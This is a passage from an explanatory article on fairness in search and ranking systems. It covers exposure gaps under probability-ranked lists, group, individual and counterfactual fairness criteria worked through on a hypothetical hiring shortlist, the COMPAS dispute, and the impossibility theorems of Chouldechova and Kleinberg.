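# Fairness definitions for search and ranking, and whether predictions can be equal across groups

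## What does a search system predict, and whom can it treat unfairly?

Fairness in search and ranking is a field of computer science that studies how systems that rank people, products and documents distribute attention, and how they portray the people who appear in their results. These systems include web search engines, a shop's product search, a recruiter's candidate search, and the recommendation feeds of music and news services. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022), a long survey of the field, groups them together because each takes a person's need for information and returns items from a collection that might meet it.

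Search engine operators don't know in advance whether a page will help the person who typed the query, so their software estimates this and orders the results by those estimates. Bad estimates can lead to unfair treatment. The harder cases are those where the estimates are accurate and the resulting order still looks unfair.

### From a query to a ranked list

When an employer types "software engineer" into a hiring site, the site can return only profiles in an index it has already built. Web search engines build their indexes from pages gathered by programs called crawlers. Fang, Singh and Tao (2024) point out in *Fairness in Search Systems* that crawlers may favour popular, well-linked pages over new ones. A page that isn't indexed can't appear in any result, however good it is.

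A quick first pass then pulls out a pool of candidates, much larger than the final list and much smaller than the whole collection. One long-standing method scores a profile higher the more often it contains the words of the query, with extra weight for words that few other profiles contain. A slower, more thorough model scores everyone in the pool. Such models learn from clicks, purchases and ratings, or from the judgments of people hired to assess results. The site sorts the pool by score, sometimes reshuffles it for variety, and displays the top of the list.

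Whatever the employer clicks goes back into the data for the next round. The catch is that the site gets feedback only on the candidates it displayed. (Lenders have the same trouble, as Ekstrand and colleagues observe: a bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.)

The score is supposed to predict *relevance*, meaning how well an item answers the query. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use the standard probabilistic reading, on which a relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who issue this query would find the applicant relevant. Relevance therefore depends on the employers as well as the applicant. If 3% of employers turn women down out of prejudice, the women's relevance can drop by up to 0.03, and a perfectly accurate model will output the lower number. Singh and Joachims raise this possibility in a footnote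 and set it aside. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) objects more broadly that researchers often use relevance as a proxy for a person's "worthiness" of attention without defining worthiness.

Many modern rankers don't produce probabilities. They are trained to place relevant items above irrelevant ones, whatever the scores are, so a score of 0.77 may mean only that an item ranks above one scored 0.76. A fairness definition based on probabilities doesn't apply to such a model until someone converts its scores into probabilities.

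### Sorting by probability, and what it does to attention

The *Probability Ranking Principle* is to sort items by their probability of relevance, from highest to lowest. Van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* states roughly that if a system ranks documents this way, and estimates the probabilities as well as its data allow, its users get the best overall results those data can give. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) describes sorting by probability of relevance as by far the most common way to compute a ranking.

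To see why sorting is best for the searcher, one needs a measure of what a ranking is worth. People look at the first result more often than the fifth, a tendency known as *position bias*, and the attention an item can expect from its position is its *exposure*. The usual measure of a ranking's worth, *discounted cumulative gain* or DCG, puts the exposure of position *j* at 1/log₂(1 + *j*). It multiplies the relevance of each item by the exposure of its position and adds up the results:

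DCG = p₁/log₂(2) + p₂/log₂(3) + p₃/log₂(4) + …

Here p₁ is the probability that the item in first place is relevant, p₂ the same for second place, and so on. If an item is ranked above one that is more likely to be relevant, swapping the two raises the total by the difference in their probabilities times the difference in exposure between their positions. The total is therefore highest only when items are sorted from most to least likely to be relevant. This holds for any attention curve that falls down the page.

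Singh and Joachims apply this to six applicants for a software engineering job, three men and three women, whose relevance differs very little:

| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure | Contribution to DCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
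| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The men's average relevance is 0.79 and the women's is 0.76, a gap of about 4%. The ranking turns this into a 45% gap in exposure, with averages of 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women, even though the predictions contain no errors. (The figure in the paper's text is 30%, but the discounts it uses give 45%.) The exact order matters very little to the employer. Swapping the third and fourth applicants gives the woman who moves up 16% more exposure, while DCG falls by 0.0007 from a total of about 2.58.

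The size of the gap in attention depends on how we assume people read. If every employer looks at exactly three profiles and stops, the women get no exposure at all. If each employer moves on to the next profile with a probability of one half, the women get an eighth of the exposure the men get. Both are standard models of browsing, and a claim that a ranking is 45% unfair depends on a model of this kind.

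The principle has a weakness even when judged only by its own goal, the searcher's benefit. In *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, Robertson (1977) showed that it holds only under certain assumptions ("IR" is information retrieval, the research field behind search engines). The main problem he identified is that the principle treats each document separately from the rest. If 70% of the people who type "python" want the programming language and 30% want the snake, every good programming page has a 0.7 probability of being relevant and every good snake page 0.3, so all the programming pages come first. The programmers are satisfied by the first page or two and gain almost nothing from the tenth, while the people who want the snake have to scroll past all of them. Fang and colleagues, following work by Hiemstra, read this early literature as discussing unfair rankings decades before the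 field used the word "fairness" for the problem.

Rankings also differ from the yes-or-no decisions, such as loans, for which researchers developed most of the formal definitions of fairness. A bank with enough money can lend to every applicant who will repay, but a ranking has only one first place, and whoever takes it keeps everyone else out. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) point out in *Fairness in Ranking* that the outcome for one item is not independent of the outcomes for the others. However, searches repeat. The same six applicants may come up again tomorrow for another employer, so a site can even out their positions over many searches, even though it can't do so in one.

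### Who can lose, and what they lose

A search system can treat three parties unfairly. The first is the *searchers*, such as the herpetologists. A company that tunes its system for average satisfaction may serve a large group well and a small one badly. If the small group then stops using the system, average satisfaction can rise. A system may also show searchers different results because of who they are. US estate agents steered minority buyers towards a limited set of neighbourhoods until the Fair Housing Act forbade it, and a property site that chose its listings by the buyer's ethnicity would be doing the same.

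A search system can also be unfair to the people and firms who supply the items, or who are the items, such as job applicants, musicians, shops and authors. Ekstrand and colleagues call them providers. In one respect, providers are in a weaker position than searchers, who can try another query if they dislike the results. Providers mostly have to wait for the right searcher to come along, and they have little say over the ranking function.

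The third party is the people and groups the results portray. They may never have used the system or supplied anything to it.

These parties can suffer two kinds of harm. *Distributional harm* occurs when someone goes without a good that the system helps to distribute. In the job example, an employer who interviews only the top three never meets the woman in fourth place, so she loses a chance at a job. *Representational harm* comes from how the system portrays people. Ekstrand and colleagues recount a case, documented by Nagel in 2021, in which a search engine displayed a row of photographs labeled "Famous Cherokee Indians". Most of the celebrities shown had no documented Cherokee ancestry or affiliation. The celebrities probably suffered little and nobody missed out on a job, but the results harmed the Cherokee nation by giving people who searched a false picture of what being Cherokee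 means.

One error can do both kinds of harm. If a catalogue mislabels a children's book, it misrepresents the author's work, and the book loses readers because parents browsing the children's section won't find it. The distinction still matters for remedies, because a site can make up for an applicant's low position today with a higher one tomorrow, but correcting a page that misrepresents a group doesn't change what earlier viewers saw.

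In competition law, "fair ranking" concerns the treatment of businesses. On 17 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a rule requiring Google to rank its unpaid results, including those inside its AI search features, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. The rule, set out in the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), comes into force on 17 December 2026. Discrimination here means favouring or punishing a publisher for its dealings with Google. Under the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google may not take into account whether a publisher advertises with it or has kept its content out of Google's AI features, and it must apply the same criteria to its own products as to rival ones. A few respondents wanted a clearer definition of "objective", but the CMA thought the plain meaning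 sufficient. Its decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), gives relevance and quality as examples of suitable criteria. The notice contains nothing about sex, race or any other grouping of people. A list sorted strictly by relevance would seem to meet the CMA's requirement, but as in the example of the six applicants, it can still give one group far less attention than another.

### Groups, individuals and base rates

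A *group* is a set of people who share a trait, called a *protected attribute*, which is usually one that discrimination law covers, such as sex, race or religion. *Group fairness* requires some average to be equal across groups, such as the share of people selected, the rate of errors or the exposure. *Individual fairness* requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar treatment. Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues formalized individual fairness in 2012. Their definition uses one measure of how far apart two people are for the task and another of how far apart their outcomes are, and it requires people who are close on the first measure to be close on the second. Whether a system counts as fair therefore depends largely on the first measure, and people seldom agree on what it should be.

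Zehlike and colleagues give an admissions example in which the two ideas can conflict. A university has eight applicants, four men and four women, and will interview the four with the highest scores on a 15-point scale. Three of those four are men. A rule that interviews should match the applicant pool would replace the fourth-ranked applicant, a man with 10 points, with the fifth, a woman with 8. Men and women would then get two interviews each, and the combined score of the four would drop from 47 to 45. By the standard of individual fairness, whether the man has a complaint depends on whether 10 and 8 count as similar scores, which someone has to decide because it can't be settled mathematically.

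The last term is the *base rate*, the share of a group for which the predicted outcome is true. If 50 of 100 male candidates on a hiring site are relevant to a query, the base rate for men is 50%. Base rates often differ between groups, and a real difference can result from past injustice. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of redlining, the American housing policies that kept Black families from buying homes in wealthier neighbourhoods. An accurate survey of family wealth will show a racial gap today, partly because those policies blocked one of the main routes to building wealth. A lender's model that uses the survey data correctly will reproduce the gap. In other cases the records are skewed, so the recorded gap is larger or smaller than the true one.

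But suppose the records are right and the predictions perfect. If 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are relevant to the employer's query, the site selects exactly those 80 people. It makes no mistakes, yet it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. To select 40 of each, it would have to pass over 10 relevant men and select 10 women who aren't relevant. A relevant man would then have an 80% chance of being selected, and a relevant woman 100%. Something is unequal either way, and better prediction can't help because the predictions are already perfect. When base rates differ, what can a system make equal across groups, and what must it leave unequal in exchange?

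## What could "equal predictions across groups" mean?

Even a site with perfect predictions has to choose what to make equal. Real sites also make mistakes, which can harm one group more than another and give people more to disagree about. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) reduces the statistical ones to three, and a single shortlist is enough to show how a site can meet one without meeting another.

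### One shortlist, five percentages

Suppose a hiring site has 1,000 candidates from group A and 1,000 from group B. For a given query, 500 of the candidates from A are relevant and 300 of those from B. The site shortlists 500 people from A and 300 from B, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and shortlisted | 400 | 240 |
| Relevant but passed over | 100 | 60 |
| Not relevant but shortlisted | 100 | 60 |
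| Not relevant and passed over | 400 | 640 |

Five percentages follow from these counts:

| Percentage | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of all candidates shortlisted | 50% | 30% | Demographic parity |
| True positive rate: share of relevant candidates shortlisted | 80% | 80% | Equal opportunity, equalized odds |
| False positive rate: share of irrelevant candidates shortlisted | 20% | 8.6% | Equalized odds |
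| Precision: share of the shortlist that is relevant | 80% | 80% | Predictive parity, sufficiency |
| Share of those passed over who are relevant | 20% | 8.6% | Sufficiency |

The site's owner can truthfully say that relevant candidates have the same chance of being shortlisted in either group, and that employers can trust the shortlist equally for both. But a critic would also be right that the site shortlists people from A far more often, and that an unsuitable candidate from A is more than twice as likely to be shortlisted as one from B.

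In symbols, G is a candidate's group, Y is 1 if the candidate is relevant, and Ŷ is 1 if the site shortlists them. R is the score behind the shortlist. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given". The three basic criteria are then:

- *Independence*, R ⊥ G: knowing someone's group doesn't help you guess their score.
- *Separation*, R ⊥ G | Y: among people with the same true outcome, knowing the group doesn't help you guess the score.
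- *Sufficiency*, Y ⊥ G | R: among people with the same score, knowing the group doesn't help you guess the true outcome.

### Equal selection rates

*Demographic parity*, also known as statistical parity, is independence applied to a yes-or-no decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The shortlist fails this test because the two rates are 50% and 30%. It also fails a looser test from discrimination law, the "80% rule", under which the lower rate should be more than 80% of the higher one. Here the lower rate is 60% of the higher one.

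Parity addresses the complaint that people from one group are rarely picked, whatever the reason. Anyone can check it without knowing who was really relevant. In *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017) count this as an advantage in fields such as employment and credit, where past discrimination makes outcome records unreliable.

Parity's weakness is that it doesn't constrain who gets picked within each group. The site could shortlist 400 relevant people from A and 400 randomly chosen people from B, about 120 of whom would be relevant. Both selection rates would be 40%. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that something like this can happen without malice if the site has little data about B. They also object that parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ.

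*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which introduced individual fairness, gives three cases in which parity holds but the result is plainly unfair.

Hiring equal shares of two groups can reduce utility. Suppose the most talented students in a minority group go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while in the majority it is the other way round. An employer who doesn't know this and looks for talent among finance students will hire the less talented minority students.

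In a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, an employer deliberately picks unqualified members of the minority so that their failure can justify turning the group away later. Dwork and colleagues report that a milder version apparently happens in practice when auditors count the minority candidates a firm interviews: the firm invites enough of them but takes less care to invite the best.

In *subset targeting*, an advertiser shows an ad to equal shares of both groups, but chooses the minority members most likely to want the product and the majority members least likely to. Almost everyone who clicks then belongs to the minority, so a click reveals a person's group. Parity for a group also doesn't guarantee parity for its subgroups. For example, an ad could reach HIV-positive people at the same rate as everyone else, but the HIV-positive people who see it could be mainly those who have AIDS.

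A model can also select men and women at the same rate because its biases cancel out, for example if it favours women on one feature and penalizes them on another. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes testing for this by measuring how much each feature contributed to each decision, then training a second model to guess people's group from those contributions alone. If the second model guesses better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently.

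### Equal error rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed *equalized odds*, which is separation for a yes-or-no decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

Their weaker version, *equal opportunity*, keeps only the condition for people who deserve the good outcome (y = 1). The shortlist satisfies equal opportunity because both groups have a true positive rate of 80%, but it fails equalized odds because their false positive rates differ (20% and 8.6%).

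These criteria address the complaint of a qualified person who was passed over and suspects that this happens more often to people from their group. How much false positives matter depends on what is being predicted. On a hiring site, a false positive leads an employer to look at an unsuitable candidate, while in crime prediction it marks a harmless person as dangerous.

Unlike parity, equalized odds always permits perfect prediction. It also gives a company a reason to collect better data about groups it predicts badly, because a model that works well only for the majority doesn't satisfy the definition.

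But a site that shortlists everybody passes too, and so does one that shortlists nobody or tosses a coin for each candidate. Equal opportunity is even easier to satisfy. The site could shortlist all 500 irrelevant candidates from A and none from B, and the true positive rates would still both be 80%.

A more serious problem is that both criteria assume Y is accurate. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrol more heavily, so a model can have equal error rates when measured against the records and still be wrong about who breaks the law. On the hiring site, prejudiced employers may have lowered the recorded relevance of people from B. Some of the 700 candidates recorded as irrelevant would then be good candidates, and equal opportunity would not protect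 them.

Error rates are also unreliable when they are calculated from few people. If only 10 candidates from B were relevant, one more miss would lower B's true positive rate from 80% to 70%. Ferrara therefore wants auditors to use statistical tests suited to the group's size, and to accept that some groups are too small to support a conclusion.

### The same meaning for the same prediction

*Predictive parity* turns the question around and starts from the people the site picked:

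P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The shortlist passes because 80% of the shortlisted candidates in each group are relevant. If only 60% of those from B were relevant, employers would learn to discount them. If 95% were, candidates from B could fairly complain that they had to meet a higher standard.

Sufficiency requires predictive parity, and it also requires that the same share of people left off the shortlist be relevant in each group. Here those shares are 20% and 8.6%, so the shortlist satisfies half of sufficiency, as well as half of separation.

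*Calibration* applies to scores. Among people with a score of s, a share s should turn out relevant, in every group g:

P(Y = 1 | R = s, G = g) = s

Suppose the site gives everyone on the shortlist a score of 0.8 and everyone else 0.2. These scores are calibrated for A, but 0.2 is too high for B, where only 8.6% of the people left off the shortlist are relevant. Giving those people 0.086 instead makes the scores calibrated in both groups without changing the shortlist or any percentage in the table. Calibrated scores therefore do not guarantee that the decisions made with them have equal error rates.

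Calibration and sufficiency are almost the same. Sufficiency means that, among people with the same score, the share who are relevant is the same in both groups. Replacing each score with that share makes the scores calibrated.

Bad systems pass these tests as well. The site could cut its shortlist for B from 300 people to five, four of them relevant. Precision would still be 80%, though the site would now miss 296 of the 300 relevant candidates. For calibration, the site could simply give everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.3. Half of A and 30% of B are relevant, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. They also put every candidate from A above every candidate from B, using no information about anybody except their group. (Multicalibration, a stricter requirement covering many overlapping groups, is one response to scores like these.)

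Barocas and colleagues conclude that each of the three basic criteria permits blatantly unfair solutions, and that none is enough to show that a system is fair.

### Removing the group label

Deleting the group label from the data, an approach called *fairness through blindness* or *fairness through unawareness*, does not guarantee any of the criteria above. The idea is that a site can't treat groups differently if it never sees who belongs to which. But a site that had never seen a group label could easily have produced the shortlist in the table.

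The main reason is that other data reveal the group. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a slight correlation with being female. One visit reveals very little, but a browsing history contains many such clues, and together they can identify someone's gender fairly accurately. If a model was using the label to improve its predictions, it will rely on other features instead once the label is removed. Dwork and colleagues mention a study that used the stated preferences of a man's male friends on Facebook to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting that field from his own profile wouldn't have hidden it.

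Sometimes a system even needs the group label to be fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do but are no more aggressive. If a driver's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus one point for group members, an insurer that looks only at car colour will charge group members more than equally aggressive drivers outside the group. An insurer that also knows the driver's group can subtract the point and recover their aggressiveness. In a linear model, ordinary regression on both variables does this automatically. Dwork's employer who recruited economics students made a similar mistake by ignoring a group difference that mattered.

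Unfairness is also hard to find or repair without group labels. Nobody can compare true positive rates across groups without knowing who is in each one. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that auditors can't apply group criteria directly when demographic information is incomplete. The repair that Hardt and colleagues designed also needs labels, because it sets a separate threshold for each group, sometimes with a lottery. Gajane and Pechenizkiy cite studies in which blindness worked for particular tasks, but it can't guarantee fairness.

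### Similar people, similar chances

All of these criteria compare averages, so they promise nothing to any particular person. Individual fairness does. In the definition by Dwork and colleagues, a system M gives each person a probability for each possible outcome, and for every two people x and y it must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d and D are the two measures described earlier, d for people and D for outcomes. For a shortlist, D is the gap between the two people's chances of getting on it. This requirement is a *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Some versions, such as the one in *FairExpand* (2025), multiply d by a constant L, which makes the limit looser or tighter.

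Suppose the distance between the two university applicants described earlier, who have 10 and 8 points on a 15-point scale, is the gap in points divided by 15. That distance is 0.13, so under individual fairness their chances of an interview may differ by at most 13 percentage points. A university that interviews the top four exceeds this limit, because it gives one of them a 100% chance and the other none. Sharp cut-offs generally fail individual fairness because the people just above and just below the line are so alike. To pass, the university would need something like a lottery in which the odds improve gradually with the score. Linear programming, a standard method, can find the system that best serves the university's own goals within the limit.

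The definition answers the complaint "someone just like me got it and I didn't". Whether the shortlist in the table passes depends on d. Suppose two candidates are at distance 0 if both are relevant or both irrelevant, and at distance 1 otherwise. All irrelevant candidates must then have the same chance, and they don't, so the shortlist fails. (With this choice of d, individual fairness implies equalized odds.)

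Selection rates may still differ. For distances of at most 1, Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap individual fairness allows between two groups equals the *earthmover distance* between them, which is the average distance the members of one group would have to move for that group to match the other. Here, 200 of B's 1,000 candidates would have to change from irrelevant to relevant, so the distance is 0.2. A perfect shortlist selects 50% of A and 30% of B, which is exactly the largest gap allowed.

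A system that gives everyone the same chance trivially meets the requirement to treat similar people similarly. Dwork and colleagues also describe a worse case. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. Under the distance measure, people with low scores are very different from people with high ones. A lender who dislikes the minority can show an openly hostile ad to everyone with a low score and still meet the requirement, because people with similar scores are treated identically. The ad drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority.

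### Who decides which people are similar?

The main objection to individual fairness is that nobody agrees on the distance measure d. Gajane and Pechenizkiy point out that the definition shifts responsibility for fairness from the predictor to d, so a discriminatory predictor can satisfy the definition if d is biased. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) says that choosing d would seem to require solving a hard problem about fairness, and *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the definition circular. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) goes further and argues that similarity between people is "essentially contested". People hold different theories of what makes two candidates alike, and any practical formula is likely to leave out something important.

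Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the measure is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They reply that institutions already use measures like this, for instance credit scores and formulas that combine grades with test results. They want these made public so that people can debate and improve them, and they expect that a regulator would often set the measure or a civil rights organization would propose it. The measure could also correct for disadvantage. A university might treat the strongest applicants from a deprived group as similar to the strongest from elsewhere, because it believes the deprived group's scores don't yet reflect their potential.

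Other researchers try to learn the measure from human judgments. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) relies on a fair-minded arbiter who answers a limited number of questions about who is similar to whom. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes an approach by Gillen and colleagues in which the arbiter only has to recognize unfair decisions on seeing them.

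The most recent attempt is by Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*. They ask experts whether person i is more similar to j or to k, which is easier to answer than "how similar are i and j?" They allow for mistakes by assuming that the expert picks k with probability

exp(d(i, j)²) / [exp(d(i, j)²) + exp(d(i, k)²)]

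This is one half when j and k are equally far from i, and close to 1 when j is much farther away. Their algorithm looks for the feature weights that best explain people's answers. They prove that it converges to the true measure as the number of people and computing steps grows. In their experiments, models trained to be fair by the learned measure were similarly fair by the true one.

These methods help if experts can recognize similarity but can't write down a formula for it. They don't help much if the experts disagree, because the proof assumes that all the answers reflect a single true measure. If one expert thinks a career break matters and another doesn't, the algorithm will return a compromise that neither holds. Publishing the measure and arguing about it seems a better way to handle disagreement, though that process is political and may never settle. Olson and colleagues report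 that the lack of a measure has kept individual fairness from wide use.

### The same person in the other group

*Counterfactual fairness* avoids comparing two different people. By the definition of Kusner and colleagues, a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group. For a candidate from B with other characteristics x:

P(Ŷ[G←A] = y | X = x, G = B) = P(Ŷ[G←B] = y | X = x, G = B)

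The arrow means "with the group set to". This involves changing more than the label in the candidate's file, because their group may have affected which school they went to or which jobs they got. The calculation needs a *causal model*, a set of equations for what influences what, including background factors that nobody observes. One infers the person's background factors from what is known about them, changes their group, and then recomputes everything that depends on it. For a driver who likes red cars, changing the group lowers the taste for red by a point but doesn't affect aggressiveness, so a price that depends on car colour changes and one that depends on aggressiveness doesn't.

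Counterfactual fairness addresses the complaint "I would have got the job if I were a man". But it doesn't require predictions to be good, so a pure lottery satisfies it. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) also found that existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness can scramble the order of people within a group.

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. If the background factors are independent of group and predictions depend only on those factors, the predictions are independent of group too. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition, accepts this for the simplest causal models in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, but denies that parity implies counterfactual fairness. Suppose a site scores candidates by how far they stand above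 their own group's average, adjusted for the group's spread. If the original scores follow a bell curve in each group, the new scores have the same distribution in both, so parity holds. Counterfactual fairness also requires that a candidate near the top of group B would have been near the top of group A, which no data can show because nobody is observed in both groups. Rosenblatt and Witter get their equivalence by letting the analyst choose a convenient causal model. Silva's argument is stronger, since someone who asks whether they were denied a job because of their sex wants to know about the actual causes.

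The causal model also determines how indirect influences are treated. Suppose a university's engineering department admits 60% of all applicants and its English department 20%, with no difference between the sexes. If 80 of 100 men apply to engineering and only 20 of 100 women do, the university admits 52% of the men and 28% of the women. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, known from a dispute over admissions at Berkeley. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in this setting counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, provided nothing else influences both sex and the other variables. The university fails demographic parity, so it would also fail counterfactual fairness, although each department admits men and women at the same rate. Some variants of counterfactual fairness treat certain routes, such as the choice of department, as legitimate, but someone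 has to decide which ones. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that one must choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes them close to the real one, which brings back much of the trouble over similarity.

Whether the shortlist with selection rates of 50% and 30% passes depends on the causal relationships behind it. If group membership comes first in the causal order and nothing else influences both group and relevance, the shortlist fails. If something else influences both, such as the region a candidate comes from, the shortlist might pass with the same counts in the table.

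## Can every kind of equality hold at once?

The shortlist of 800 candidates has the same true positive rate and the same precision in groups A and B, but the false positive rates are 20% and 8.6%. In general, even a more careful site couldn't equalize the false positive rates while keeping the other two measures equal. The reason became clear during an argument over a score that American courts use.

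### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial product that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to be arrested again. Judges in some parts of the United States see the rating when they decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 a team of journalists obtained the ratings of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with what happened over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a rating of 5 or more as "higher risk" and gives figures from which this table follows:

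| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share rated lower risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

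ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, argued that its precision was similar across races, meaning that a higher-risk rating was correct about as often for Black defendants as for white ones. A judge could therefore read the rating the same way for both. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that the scores were also roughly calibrated by race. ProPublica replied to the company that this was the perspective of the judges who used the product, and that the ratings looked very different to defendants wrongly marked as future criminals.

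Both sides calculated correctly. COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to 805 Black defendants who were not arrested again. That is 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not arrested again, and 37% of the 2,174 who received higher-risk ratings. For white defendants, the same two calculations give 23% and 41%. Black defendants did much worse on the first measure and slightly better on the second because the two measures divide the same number by different totals.

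*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes a flaw in the data, which included too many people who had been arrested again. Correcting this lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes precision, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. The mistake therefore does not explain the error gap that started the argument.

### The equation behind the dispute

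Chouldechova showed that the four rates in the table depend on one another. For a group of N people, p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is precision.

1. The group contains pN people for whom the outcome is true. The system catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) true positives.
2. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. With a precision of 80%, for example, there is one false positive for every four true ones.
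3. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people for whom the outcome is false gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

On the hiring site, precision is 80% and the false negative rate is 20% in both groups. The equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for A and 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6% for B. Only the first factor differs, and the site can't control it because it depends only on the base rate.

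To raise B's false positive rate to A's 20%, the site would have to shortlist 140 irrelevant people from B. Keeping precision at 80% would then require shortlisting 560 relevant people, but B has only 300. The site could instead lower A's false positive rate to 8.6%, but at the same precision, A's shortlist would shrink to about 171 relevant people and 43 irrelevant ones. The site would then find 34% of the relevant candidates from A and 80% of those from B.

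Precision and both error rates can sometimes be equal across groups without perfect prediction. If the site shortlists half the relevant people in each group and nobody else, precision is 100%, the false positive rate is zero and the false negative rate is 50% in both groups. But a third of the people passed over in A are relevant, compared with 18% in B, so the list still fails sufficiency.

Different base rates made a large gap in COMPAS's false positive rates unavoidable at equal precision, though not the exact gap that ProPublica found. If precision and the false negative rate had been the same for both races, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. Most of the rest comes from the cut-off, which flagged 72% of the Black defendants who were arrested again but only 52% of the white ones. Slightly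 better precision for Black defendants partly offset this. Moving the cut-off wouldn't have removed the gap. Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at a threshold of 7, which some critics preferred.

She also calculated how the imbalance could affect sentences. If a higher-risk rating adds a fixed penalty to a sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between the races is that penalty times the gap in false positive rates. With the Broward figures and a penalty of one extra year in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than white ones.

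### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's equation covers yes-or-no predictions. Search engines and risk tools usually produce scores, and one might hope that the finer scale leaves more room. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it doesn't. They asked for calibration in every group and for two kinds of balance:

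- *Balance for the positive class*: people who turn out positive have the same average score in every group.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who turn out negative have the same average score in every group.

The balance conditions apply the idea of equal error rates to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

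The proof is short. Calibration forces a group's average score to equal its base rate p, since at every score s a share s of the people are positive. Let x be the average score of the negatives and y the average score of the positives. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation for x multiplies (1 − y) by a different number in each group, so x can be the same in both only if 1 − y is zero. Then y = 1 and x = 0, which means every positive has a score of 1 and every negative has a score of 0.

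The hiring site's calibrated scores are 0.8 for shortlisted candidates in both groups, and 0.2 in A and 0.086 in B for everyone else. Relevant candidates have similar average scores in the two groups, 0.68 in A and 0.66 in B, but irrelevant candidates average 0.32 in A and 0.15 in B.

If base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies all three conditions, but it doesn't help an employer choose between applicants. Better solutions sometimes exist, but if people with identical data must get identical scores, deciding whether there is one is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a panel of human judges who rated defendants by intuition would face the same limits.

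Exact equality is a lot to ask, so Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If the three conditions hold to within a proportion ε, then either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other or the positives in each group average at least 1 − f(ε), where

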